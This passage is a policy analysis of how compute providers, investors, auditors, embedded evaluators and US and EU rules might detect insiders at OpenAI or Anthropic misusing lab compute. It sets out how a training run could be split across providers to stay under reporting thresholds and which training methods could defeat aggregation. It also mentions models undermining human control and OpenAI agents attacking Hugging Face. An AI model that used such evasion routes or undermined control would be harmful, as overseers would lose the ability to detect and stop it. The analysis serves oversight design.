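The board can also ask for the records, and at Anthropic it will have some independence from management. According to the company's prospectus, a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic generally elects a majority of the directors. But the founders' company will hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other shareholder matters, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, chairs the board. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.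 Even a fully independent director would normally have to get compute records from management, which may include the people under suspicion.

### Investors, licensees and resellers

Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after the October 2025 agreement, and includes part of OpenAI's profit or loss in its own accounts. It therefore needs OpenAI's results every quarter, and can probably estimate how much OpenAI spends on computing elsewhere. Microsoft also had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board for a few months, but gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining the partnership. An observer might have heard about large compute plans, but was unlikely to hear about individual jobs.

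Microsoft also has a licence to OpenAI's models and products. The October 2025 agreement added rights, until 2030 at the latest, to OpenAI's confidential research methods, including models meant only for internal use. It is unclear whether these research rights survived the April 2026 revision. If they did, Microsoft might learn of an important unreleased model, but it would not learn who was running the model or how many copies there were. Insiders who had trained a model in secret would also be unlikely to share it with a licensee.

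Amazon and Google have less formal power over Anthropic than their investments suggest. Google has invested about $23 billion and holds at least 6.6 per cent of the company, Hindustan Times reports. According to Mowshowitz, both companies receive shares without voting rights. They can't vote for directors who would press management for compute records, although a supplier and investor of that size can ask for them informally.

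As resellers, the cloud companies get more detailed and more current information. They bill their own customers for Claude, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic, so they know which customers use Claude, how much they use and what they pay. Anthropic warns of this commercial visibility in its prospectus. Sales through the cloud companies accounted for 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023, according to Hindustan Times.

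In principle, Amazon could compare the Claude usage it bills for with the amount of inference on Anthropic's chips in Amazon's data centres. A large gap would prove little, because Anthropic also sells Claude directly and its own staff use it heavily. Amazon would need Anthropic's figures for direct sales and staff use to tell whether any inference was still unexplained.

Amazon and Google may also want to keep sales data separate from measurements from Anthropic's machines, because combining the two could look like spying on a competitor. Hindustan Times notes that Anthropic's ties to the cloud companies have already attracted antitrust scrutiny.

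### Chip designers and lenders

Nvidia sells chips to many of the companies that rent computing to OpenAI and Anthropic, so it can add up deliveries that no single provider sees in full. But it may not know which of a provider's customers will use a given batch, and it doesn't supply Amazon's Trainium chips or Google's TPUs, so its sales records give only a rough idea of how much computing the labs rent. The records also don't show what the labs do with it.

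A chip designer could learn more if its chips sent measurements back to it. In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software that data centre operators can install to track the power draw and utilisation of their GPUs. If every provider used it and shared the results, Nvidia could see activity across many sites. But operators decide whether to install it, and the utilisation figures would have the same limits for Nvidia as for a single provider. Google and Broadcom presumably know as much about TPU production as Nvidia does about the production of its own chips.

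Lenders mainly want to know whether the lab will pay. Augment names the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone as arranging finance for Anthropic's TPU leases. Such firms need to know how many chips secure a loan, what the chips are worth and when payments are due. They may get regular reports on the chips, and a lender to several sites could see a good part of a lab's capacity. The lab owes rent even if the chips sit idle, so a lender has little financial reason to ask what the lab uses them for.

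### Auditors and readers of financial filings

A lab's financial auditor can see the lab's total spending across all providers, because it can inspect the providers' invoices and the lab's internal accounts. It also has to check how the lab divides its costs between serving customers and research, which gives it a rough view of the kinds of work. It usually gets this information weeks or months afterwards.

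Misuse of compute could still go unnoticed in accurate accounts. One per cent of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending in the first half of 2026 was about $90 million. If a group spent that much on a private training run and recorded it as research, the totals for overall spending and research spending would both be correct. An auditor looks for errors that would mislead investors and has little reason to ask whether the board approved a particular experiment.

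Readers of securities filings see a summary of those accounts. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were 300 per cent higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while revenue was 1,368 per cent higher. Such figures can help an analyst see whether research spending is growing faster than the business, but they are much too broad to identify a project. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, so outsiders still depend largely on leaks and company announcements for information about its spending.

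Suppliers' filings can fill some gaps, but they are least informative about some of the largest contracts. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic appear in those companies' filings only within larger totals. SpaceX's prospectus is more specific because the contract matters more to its business. The prospectus gives the monthly payment, and Augment, drawing on it, describes the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis as having more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and 300 megawatts of capacity. Analysts disagree about how much hardware the contract covers, even though its terms are public. Augment describes it as exclusive access to that one site, while Cape Fear Advisors reads the same filing as covering two clusters.

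### Satellite images and permits

Epoch AI tracks large data centres without access to the buildings or the lab's accounts. It uses satellite images, permits and company announcements. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a site's cooling equipment gives a good clue to its power capacity. Analysts estimate the size in roughly this way:

1. They find the site and use images taken over time to see when builders finish each part.
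2. They count the cooling units on the roofs or beside the buildings and measure the fans.
3. They estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and so how much power the site can use.
4. They use permits and company statements to check the estimate and identify the chips, then convert power into an amount of computing.

Each step adds uncertainty, and Colossus 1 offers a rough check on the last one. At one kilowatt per chip, the figure used earlier for H100s, 300 megawatts would power 300,000 chips, about a third more than the 220,000 in Augment's account. Part of the difference may come from newer chips, which can use more power than an H100 and do more work.

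Working out how much computing one lab has is even harder, because satellite images don't show who rents the machines. For example, the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute is 50 per cent higher than the lower end. An estimate with that much uncertainty can show a lab doubling in size, but not a group taking control of one per cent of the lab's chips.

Satellite images would be more useful if insiders tried to build a large data centre of their own, since the construction would be visible for months. Diverting chips that the lab already rents would be much easier and wouldn't change how the building looks from above.

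### Anthropic's outside evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI the same day. These evaluators might be able to see a lab's work across all its providers without combining the providers' records.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced the first arrangement, under which the company had begun to give "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

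The terms give METR fairly strong publication rights. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of a chapter in the company's risk report.

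Anthropic said in its September post on measurements that embedded evaluators would monitor figures like those it had published, which include how it allocates compute. The October update lists compute information as too commercially sensitive for Anthropic to publish, but something it is willing to show evaluators. METR should therefore be able to see how much computing goes to each broad kind of work. Whether it can look up who submitted a particular job depends on whether Anthropic's risk assessment teams can, and the company doesn't appear to have said.

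METR has worked with compute data before. Its staff examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German republication of METR's summary. They saw figures for training compute by area, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones, and they interviewed employees. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work was separate from the embedded evaluations and began well before them.

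The project shows what an outsider can do with a lab's aggregate figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. No provider could have reached these conclusions from its own machines, because it would have needed both the lab's total training compute and its models' results.

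METR also learned of three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October, but Anthropic supplied the list and the codenames. If insiders had trained a fourth model and kept it off the list, METR would have had to find it some other way, perhaps through an interview or a mismatch in the compute figures. Compute figures by area might not reveal a small training run.

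The public gets much less information than METR does. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too, which would add to the danger.

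METR disagreed with Anthropic despite these limits. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted Anthropic's view that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. No one has tested whether METR could report misuse by Anthropic's leaders as freely, though the published terms on risks and incidents seem to allow it.

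### OpenAI's outside evaluators

On 16 November, OpenAI named four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Most of them have narrower tasks than METR has at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Published arrangement | What it will examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine human control during training, tests or internal use |
| METR | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor its models |
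| Transluce | On-site pilot for six weeks | OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception |
| Goodfire | Embedded researchers, using Goodfire's own software | The inner workings of models, to find and correct problems during training |

OpenAI says these evaluators may receive saved copies of models, source code, training data, records from monitoring systems and interviews with staff, depending on the task. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this list, which may not be complete but doesn't include compute allocation or logs of who submitted jobs. METR's first assessment concerns one known training run, so METR has no obvious reason to request the records of every other job for it.

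Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the arrangements fell short of Altman's September pledge. Other critics have focused on access to people. Apollo's staff may speak only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and if anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The evaluators also can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

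That rule matters more for insider misuse than for most safety problems. An employee who suspected a senior colleague might well turn to an outside evaluator, who would have to notify the company. If the notice went to someone involved, the colleague would find out. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say publicly if OpenAI refuses.

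All these evaluations mainly test for misbehavior by models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes looking for models that try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors. But a model that helped a chief executive plan a seizure of power might be doing exactly what its user asked. Evaluators could find evidence of this by accident if they read records of internal use, but most of their tests would look for disobedience. They would be more likely to find a secret loyalty, because someone would have had to train it into the model.

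Time is another limit. After OpenAI's AI agents attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI for a total of six days. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Searching months of job logs for unreported misuse would be harder, because the investigators would not have a known incident to start from.

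By December 2026 the embedded programmes had started but had produced little information about compute. METR's November reports on Anthropic came from the earlier project, and Apollo's four months at OpenAI run into 2027.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of its text. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the whole system.

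None of these promises mentions compute records. The auditor is supposed to assess whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", and those controls concern what models can do and whether they behave properly. An auditor could reasonably ask for job logs to test the controls, but a company could refuse without clearly breaking the agreement.

The accord also does little to connect what different companies know. Google, Nvidia and xAI signed as model developers. They or their affiliates also supply chips or computing to other labs, but they did not promise to report on those customers. Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six companies that signed. The accord creates no common auditor and sets no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so evaluators at two labs might collect records that nobody could compare.

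Both labs have used their evaluators to show that they are keeping their promises under the accord. The government has mostly left the details to the labs. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of federal officials that Trump announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Its report is due around the start of February 2027.

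## Rules and proposals for combining providers' records

Suppose a lab splits the training run from the earlier example, 3.1 × 10^26 operations, equally among four providers, so that each hosts about 7.8 × 10^25. If the law requires providers to report any run above 10^26 operations, none of the four has to report its share, although the whole run is about three times the threshold.

A government that wants to know a lab's total computing use can ask the lab or add up the providers' records. The lab knows the total however many providers it uses, but the government has to trust the figure it reports. Providers' records are harder for a lab to falsify, though each covers only part of the work. Legislators have mostly chosen to ask the lab.

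In finance, "structuring" means breaking a large payment into small ones to avoid a reporting limit. Researchers use the same word for splitting AI compute among providers to keep each part below a reporting threshold. In 2024 Heim and colleagues thought this would be very hard to do with a frontier model. They expected each new generation of models to need about ten times the compute of the last, so a lab would need more than ten providers to keep every part of a next-generation training run below a threshold set just above existing models. They doubted that a lab could find so many. Their argument is less reassuring now that Anthropic has large contracts with eight suppliers and smaller ones with several more, all for ordinary commercial reasons.

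### A plan for adding up the records

Seferis and Fist, whose threshold test for recognising training was described earlier, also proposed a way for a central body to detect a training run that a customer had split among providers. They argue that it would work if five assumptions hold, but they haven't tested it in real data centres. Some of the assumptions fit OpenAI and Anthropic better than others.

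| Assumption | How well it fits OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten providers can host frontier training | Doubtful, given how many suppliers each lab has, but the exact number matters little to the method |
| Providers can measure each job without reading its code or data | Reasonable for an ordinary cloud contract, doubtful where a lab runs leased machines itself |
| Providers can verify who their customers are | Easy for two such well-known companies |
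| Providers share key facts about large jobs with each other or a central body | Not yet met, and the main political obstacle |
| A developer wants to finish a frontier model within about 18 months | Very likely, since training typically takes about 100 days |

The method uses measurements that providers can already take from their clusters. For each large job, the central body would need the number of operations, the start and end times, the speed of the network between the machines and the amount of data the job exchanged with other clusters. The provider would identify the customer by a code instead of a name. All providers would have to use the same code for each customer, because otherwise nobody could match the records. The code would do very little to hide the customer's identity, since so few customers rent 100,000 chips.

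The central body would then link the records in this way:

1. It collects all the jobs under one identifier that might be training. Providers screen for these at about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the legal threshold, so that they also report the parts of a larger run.
2. It adds up jobs that ran one after another, because each could have continued training the model that the previous one produced.
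3. It looks for jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, and adds those up too.
4. It combines both kinds of job, in case the customer divided the run both ways.
5. If any of these sums exceeds the threshold for total operations or for operations per second, it marks the customer for inspection.

In the four-way split, each part is 78 times the screening level, so all four providers would report their parts. The central body would then add them up to get the full 3.1 × 10^26.

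The speed limit would also help providers detect a split run. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that a developer who stayed below it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model. By then, they argue, the rest of the field would have advanced. For a run of 10^26 operations, a three-year limit is about 1.1 × 10^18 operations per second, or the peak output of roughly 1,100 of the chips in the example. If the four providers each ran a quarter of the example's cluster for 90 days, each part would run at 10^19 operations per second, about nine times the limit. Each provider could therefore flag its own part without seeing the others. The combined record would add evidence that the four jobs belonged to one run.

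### When the plan would fail

Seferis and Fist find one way a divided run could defeat their method. If the parts could train almost independently, with hardly any data passing between them, the central body would have no sign that they belonged together. As a possible example, they mention training several specialised parts of a model separately and combining them at the end. Researchers have tried this only far below frontier scale. Detection would be harder still if each part could also be small.

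They don't expect the DiLoCo family of training methods to defeat their plan in its present form, because even with 500 or 1,000 times less communication, a frontier model would still transfer a lot of data, and at regular intervals. They propose setting the limit on data exchange a few orders of magnitude below what ordinary training would need. The streaming version of DiLoCo cut the exchange about 400-fold in the test described earlier, so it would still have exceeded a limit set at a thousandth of the normal amount.

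Transformer suggests that a government programme for sharing information among providers could stop a customer from hiding a run by splitting it across them. But it warns that reinforcement learning might not need the large sites and cable projects that make training easy to monitor.

Thresholds also become outdated. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that training becomes about three times as efficient each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train this year might take 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. They want experts to review the thresholds regularly, but a legislature may need years to change a threshold set by statute.

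They also concede that a threshold for large training runs would not catch someone who removes the safety training from a model with public parameters, since this takes little computing. They see this as a problem mainly for future open models, but insiders could also remove the safety training from a lab's closed models.

The plan would also flag a frontier lab too often, because step 2 adds up successive jobs without proof that one continued another. At the speed and utilisation in the earlier example, the two to three million H100-equivalents that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would perform 10^26 operations in 23 to 35 hours. The plan would therefore mark OpenAI for inspection more or less permanently, without giving an inspector a reason to examine one job rather than another.

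### What American rules have asked of providers

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to tell the Department of Commerce about their training runs above 10^26 operations, how they protected the resulting models from theft, and the results of safety tests. Companies that owned or were developing very large clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. The order also directed the department to require cloud providers to report foreign customers who used their machines to train a large model.

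The cluster duty applied above 10^20 operations per second, which is the peak speed of the 100,000-chip cluster in the example. Four clusters a quarter of that size, at four different providers, would each have fallen below the threshold.

For American labs, the order relied on self-reporting. Heim and colleagues noted that it included no way to check these reports, and suggested using providers' records for that. They wanted to extend know-your-customer rules, which require a provider to establish and record who its customer is, to American companies developing frontier models. They expected this to need new legislation. The emergency powers behind the order's cloud provisions apply to dealings with foreigners. The law behind its domestic requirements lets the government request information but doesn't establish continuous reporting.

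The Commerce Department proposed its rule for cloud providers on 29 January 2024. In its announcement, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security described the rule as a way to stop foreign hackers from using American cloud services. The announcement did not mention misuse by an American customer's own staff.

Under the text of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024), a provider would have to find out whether each customer was American. For foreign customers, it would verify their identity and keep records of their address, means of payment and owners, and of the internet addresses they used. It would keep these records for at least two years after the account closed. If a foreign customer's deal could lead to the training of a large model with dangerous cyber capabilities, the provider would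 have 15 days to report it. The report would include:

- the estimated number of operations in the training run
- its expected start and end dates
- the main type of accelerator
- how the customer protects the trained model from theft
- any security breach or "insider threat" event in the past four years that gave someone unauthorised access to the model or its source code

The last item comes closest to addressing insiders, but it covers incidents the customer already knows about and is willing to disclose. More importantly, the rule would not apply to an account if the customer and its main owners were all American. OpenAI and Anthropic would almost certainly be exempt, so their providers would not have to report even an openly declared run of 10^27 operations.

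Two examples in the proposal describe arrangements much like those the labs now use. In one, an American company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in credits for its own cloud. The company has to report the deal if it has reason to think the developer will use the credits to train a large model. In the other, an American company trains a model for a foreign customer on machines in a building owned by a third company. The company training the model has to report it, but the example places no such duty on the building's owner. A similar rule for American labs might therefore produce few reports from the owners of leased sites.

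Commerce had not made the proposal final by March 2025 and does not appear to have done so since. On 20 January 2025, Executive Order 14148 revoked the part of Order 14110 that called for reports on training, according to a U.S. government notice of March 2026. A 2021 order that called for the identity checks remains among the measures under a national emergency that the president has continued, so Commerce could probably still require those checks.

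California came closer to a rule for domestic customers. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who rented enough computing to train a frontier model and to ask about the customer's purpose. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, and the law California passed a year later did not include these requirements.

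Later federal measures have focused on China and other rivals. In January 2025 Commerce published the AI Diffusion Rule, which Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* describes as partly an attempt to restrict China's access to AI computing through data centres in other countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. A separate rule, published the day after the Diffusion Rule, introduced a "Know Your Customer" form, but it was for companies that manufacture and package chips.

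The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department doesn't treat renting out computing over the internet as an export, so its export controls cover the chips but not remote use of them. The bill would let the department require licences for such use and punish violations. It still needed approval from the Senate and the president, and even if enacted, it would not combine providers' records of an American lab's work in the United States.

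### What developers have to report

Laws aimed at developers avoid the problem of training runs split across providers, because they place the duty on the company that knows the total computing used. The table compares three of these laws with the revoked executive order.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who reports to whom | Information about compute | Information about internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
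| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Developer to the Department of Commerce | Training runs above 10^26 operations | None required |
| EU AI Act | Duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 | Developer to the European Commission | Notice when a model passes 10^25 operations; each model's training compute on request | Little, because the Act exempts research and development before release |
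| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services and the public | No total | Summaries of the developer's own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Developer to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | No total | Broadly follows California's approach |

Illinois' SB 315 also puts its duties on developers.

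The EU gets the most information about compute. The example run is 31 times the EU's threshold, and the developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks even if it had trained the model at four providers. But the Commission's figures cover particular models, so they don't include the computing a lab uses to run its models or to do experiments that never lead to a release.

California gets more information about internal use. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risks from using its own models internally. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. They don't have to say how many copies the developer's staff run or who runs them. The law also defines catastrophic risk quite narrowly, covering help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes that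 a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape control. If an executive directed a model to help him take power, that might not fit any of these categories.

SB 53's whistleblower protections may do more to expose insiders, because a colleague may know why someone ran a job, which compute records cannot show. Large developers must give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers, and must regularly share these reports with officers and directors. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share the report with that person.

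Under these laws, no authority receives a figure for a lab's total compute across all its providers, and providers don't have to confirm what the lab reports. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic may see more of its compute figures than any of these authorities does.

### Objections to pooling the records

Labs would object that the records reveal trade secrets. A competitor who saw a sudden rise in training could estimate when to expect the next model and roughly how large it will be. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could send a report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, instead of sending all their measurements. That would protect labs well but work badly against a training run split across providers. In the four-way split, each provider's total is below the threshold, so a provider that looked only at totals would have no grounds for suspicion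 and would send nothing. A central body can add up the parts only if it receives records of jobs that don't look suspicious on their own, so it would need strict rules on who could read them.

Competition law raises a different problem, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete for the same customers. If they told each other how much computing they sold to Anthropic, they could use the figures to set prices or, in Google's case, to compete with Claude. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) suggests that providers send commercially sensitive figures only to the government, which would not pass them on to other providers.

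They also suggest using private set intersection, a cryptographic method, for customers close to a threshold. It lets two providers compare customer lists and learn only which names appear on both. A provider could then discover that a customer just below the threshold was also using a lot of computing elsewhere, without seeing the rest of the other provider's list. Heim and Egan propose internal warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. Each provider in the four-way split would reach 78 per cent, enough to trigger the first warning.

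For OpenAI and Anthropic, though, this comparison would reveal little, since their press releases and filings already show that they use several providers. Outsiders don't know how much work each provider runs for them, or what kind. Reporting to the government would supply more of that information and is also simpler.

Know-your-customer compliance cost financial firms in the United States and Canada an estimated $56.7 billion in 2022. Heim and Egan respond to the comparison with banking by arguing that those rules affect every customer, while a threshold of 10^26 operations would affect only a few developers, who could easily afford the paperwork. In 2023, a run that large would have cost at least $350 million on rented machines. Their argument works well for a rule that covers only runs above the threshold, but detecting divided runs requires records of much smaller jobs. At the same prices,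 a job at Seferis and Fist's screening level of 10^24 operations would cost about $3.5 million, so many more companies would have to take part.

Governments could also use the records for surveillance. Heim and colleagues point out that Chinese law requires companies to help intelligence services, and that the US government used its foreign intelligence powers in 2022 to get access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. They propose confidential computing, so that providers could not hand over a customer's code and data even if ordered to. For customers in allied countries, providers could report to the customer's own government instead of the US government.

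These measures protect content better than they protect compute records, which a government would need to read. Forethought counts heads of state among the people most likely to use AI to seize power, and a president who controlled the central body could watch every lab's activity and have officials ignore anything suspicious at a friendly one. This risk would be smaller if a legislature or court could also inspect the records.

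The providers might not report honestly either. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider with close financial ties to a lab has an unusually strong incentive to help it file false reports, because both profit from rapid progress. They recommend outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers, and suggest that governments might eventually license providers. When a lab uses several providers, a false report from one might be easier to detect, because the central body could compare two providers' records of the same data transfer. It could not use this check on a job that ran at a single provider.

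### What happened at Archegos

The collapse of Archegos Capital Management in March 2021 shows what can happen when several firms each see only part of a customer's activity. Archegos, which managed the investor Bill Hwang's fortune, used total return swaps, contracts under which a bank pays a client the gains on a share and the client covers the losses. It held large positions in the same few companies through several banks, and each bank could see only the swaps it had sold. Archegos's total exposure reached $160 billion, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. When the shares fell and Archegos could not pay, the banks lost more than $10 billion, about $5.5 billion of it at Credit Suisse.

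The banks had asked Archegos about its positions elsewhere, and prosecutors later showed that it had lied to them. A jury convicted Hwang of fraud in 2024. In this respect the case supports a central record, because only the customer knew the total, and it had good reason to hide it.

But a July 2021 report by the law firm Paul, Weiss, commissioned by Credit Suisse, put much of the blame on the bank. Archegos had repeatedly exceeded the bank's risk limits, and managers had failed to act on the warnings. Credit Suisse could have demanded more collateral without knowing anything about the other banks. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, reported in 2022 that it could trace the growth of Archegos's positions using derivatives data that European law already required firms to submit. Combining records therefore doesn't help much unless someone examines them in time and has the authority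 to act.

The comparison with AI labs fails in three important ways. Regulators can add up a client's swaps to learn roughly how much the banks could lose, which is what they need to know, but adding up a lab's operations would not show them what the computing was for. The banks also stood to lose billions, whereas a provider normally gets paid no matter what an insider runs on its machines. Finally, Archegos misled outsiders about its total exposure, but an insider can divert chips the lab already rents without changing the lab's total.

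## What one provider or several could tell about insider misuse

Splitting a lab's work across providers hides the total from each of them, but it can also make an unauthorised project a larger part of what one provider sees. Suppose a lab rents 1,000,000 chips and a group inside it runs its own project on 20,000 of them. The project would use 2% of the chips if the lab rented them all from one company, but 10% of one company's chips if the lab rented 200,000 from each of five and the project ran entirely on that company's share.

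### A project on 20,000 of a million chips

| | Sole provider | One of five, if the whole project runs there | Each of five, if the project runs equally at all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's chips at this provider | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Chips working on the project | 20,000 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Project's share of what the provider sees | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| Can the provider work out the lab's total from its own records? | Yes | No | No |

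Whether 10 per cent stands out depends on how much the lab's work normally varies. Suppose the number of chips doing training at each of five sites typically rises or falls by 10,000 from week to week, and each site varies independently. For a provider that hosts one site, the 20,000-chip project would be twice the usual change. Across all five sites, some rises and falls cancel out, so the usual change in the total is about 22,400 chips (10,000 × √5). A sole provider that looked only at the total could mistake the project for an ordinary weekly change. The project is therefore about 2.2 times as conspicuous at the smaller provider, rather than five times.

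The sites would probably not vary independently, because labs move work between providers. When Anthropic's software shifts a job from Amazon to Google, Amazon's figure falls and Google's rises, but the total stays the same. If most of the variation came from such moves, a sole provider could spot insider misuse more easily than one of several could.

A sole provider could also examine each site separately, and would then see the same 10 per cent as the smaller provider. It always has at least as much information as any one of the five. The smaller provider's only advantage is having fewer places to look, which might matter if nobody at the larger company checks the figures for individual sites.

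If the lab's chips were already busy, 20,000 chips' worth of other jobs would have to stop or move to make room for the project. A sole provider could also see whether those jobs had stopped or moved. One of five providers would see only that the mix of work on its own machines had changed, as it does whenever the lab moves jobs for ordinary reasons.

Neither one provider nor several together could tell what the project is for. At best, a provider could tell the lab that 20,000 chips seemed to have switched from serving customers to training. The lab could answer that it was running an experiment, and the provider's measurements would fit that explanation as well as they fit misuse.

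### What minimum commitments do to the bill

Suppose the lab pays $2 an hour for each chip it uses and nothing for idle ones. Running the project for 90 days on chips that would otherwise have been idle would add $86.4 million to the bill. Someone at the lab would have to approve the payment, and someone at the provider might ask what had changed. If the lab had already agreed to pay for those chips whether it used them or not, the bill would stay the same, and there would be no extra payment to approve or ask about.

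Anthropic has to pay for much of its computing whether or not it uses it. In a draft of its prospectus, the company told investors that about 80 per cent of its planned $518 billion of spending was non-cancelable or payable regardless of usage, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Even with such a commitment, Google would still have to keep records of Anthropic's actual spending to work out how far it fell short of the minimum.

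Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $265.6 billion by the end of June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and says its compute base "did not fluctuate with in-period demand". Its compute spending therefore depends heavily on when suppliers deliver capacity, and an outsider can infer little from that spending about how the company is using the capacity.

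Scarcity makes diverted chips easier to notice inside the lab. Anthropic says customers want more of its service than its compute can supply, so a project on 20,000 chips would probably take them from colleagues. Those colleagues might complain, but the provider wouldn't necessarily hear about it. If the lab then rented replacements from another company, that company would see only a new order from a growing customer. A sole provider would at least have records of both the changed use of the old chips and the new order.

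### Whether a provider could make a lab stop

A sole provider could stop the project by cutting off all 1,000,000 of the lab's chips. One of five providers could cut off only 200,000. If the project was running on those chips, this would interrupt it, but the lab could restart it with another provider, using only 2.5 per cent of the remaining 800,000 chips.

A provider that supplied a fifth of a lab's compute could still put pressure on the rest of the lab by threatening to withdraw it. The board would have a strong reason to find out what the provider was worried about. The threat would also be more believable than a threat to shut down the whole company.

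The strength of this pressure depends on the market for chips. In spring 2026 Anthropic had a "severe compute deficit", according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold growth, but revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. A lab that short of chips would struggle to replace a fifth of them, while the provider could easily find another customer. If chips became plentiful, the lab could replace the provider more easily, and the provider would lose more by dropping the lab.

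The contracts limit what a provider can threaten. Neither side can cancel Anthropic's Broadcom leases unless the other defaults. Tom's Hardware lists the conditions under which Anthropic can leave its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, but not those under which the suppliers could suspend its service. For most of OpenAI's commitments, it is unclear whether even OpenAI can cancel.

SpaceXAI can give 90 days' notice from early 2027, but an unauthorised project could do a lot in that time. At the speed and utilisation in the earlier example, 20,000 chips would perform about 6.2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, an eighth of the number used to train Grok 4. Removing a model's guardrails would take far fewer operations. To stop misuse in progress, a provider would need the right to suspend service immediately.

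Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, claimed something closer to that in May 2026, when he wrote on X that the company "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Fortune (2026) noted that the press release did not include this condition. The programmer Simon Willison said Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm, and called the condition a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

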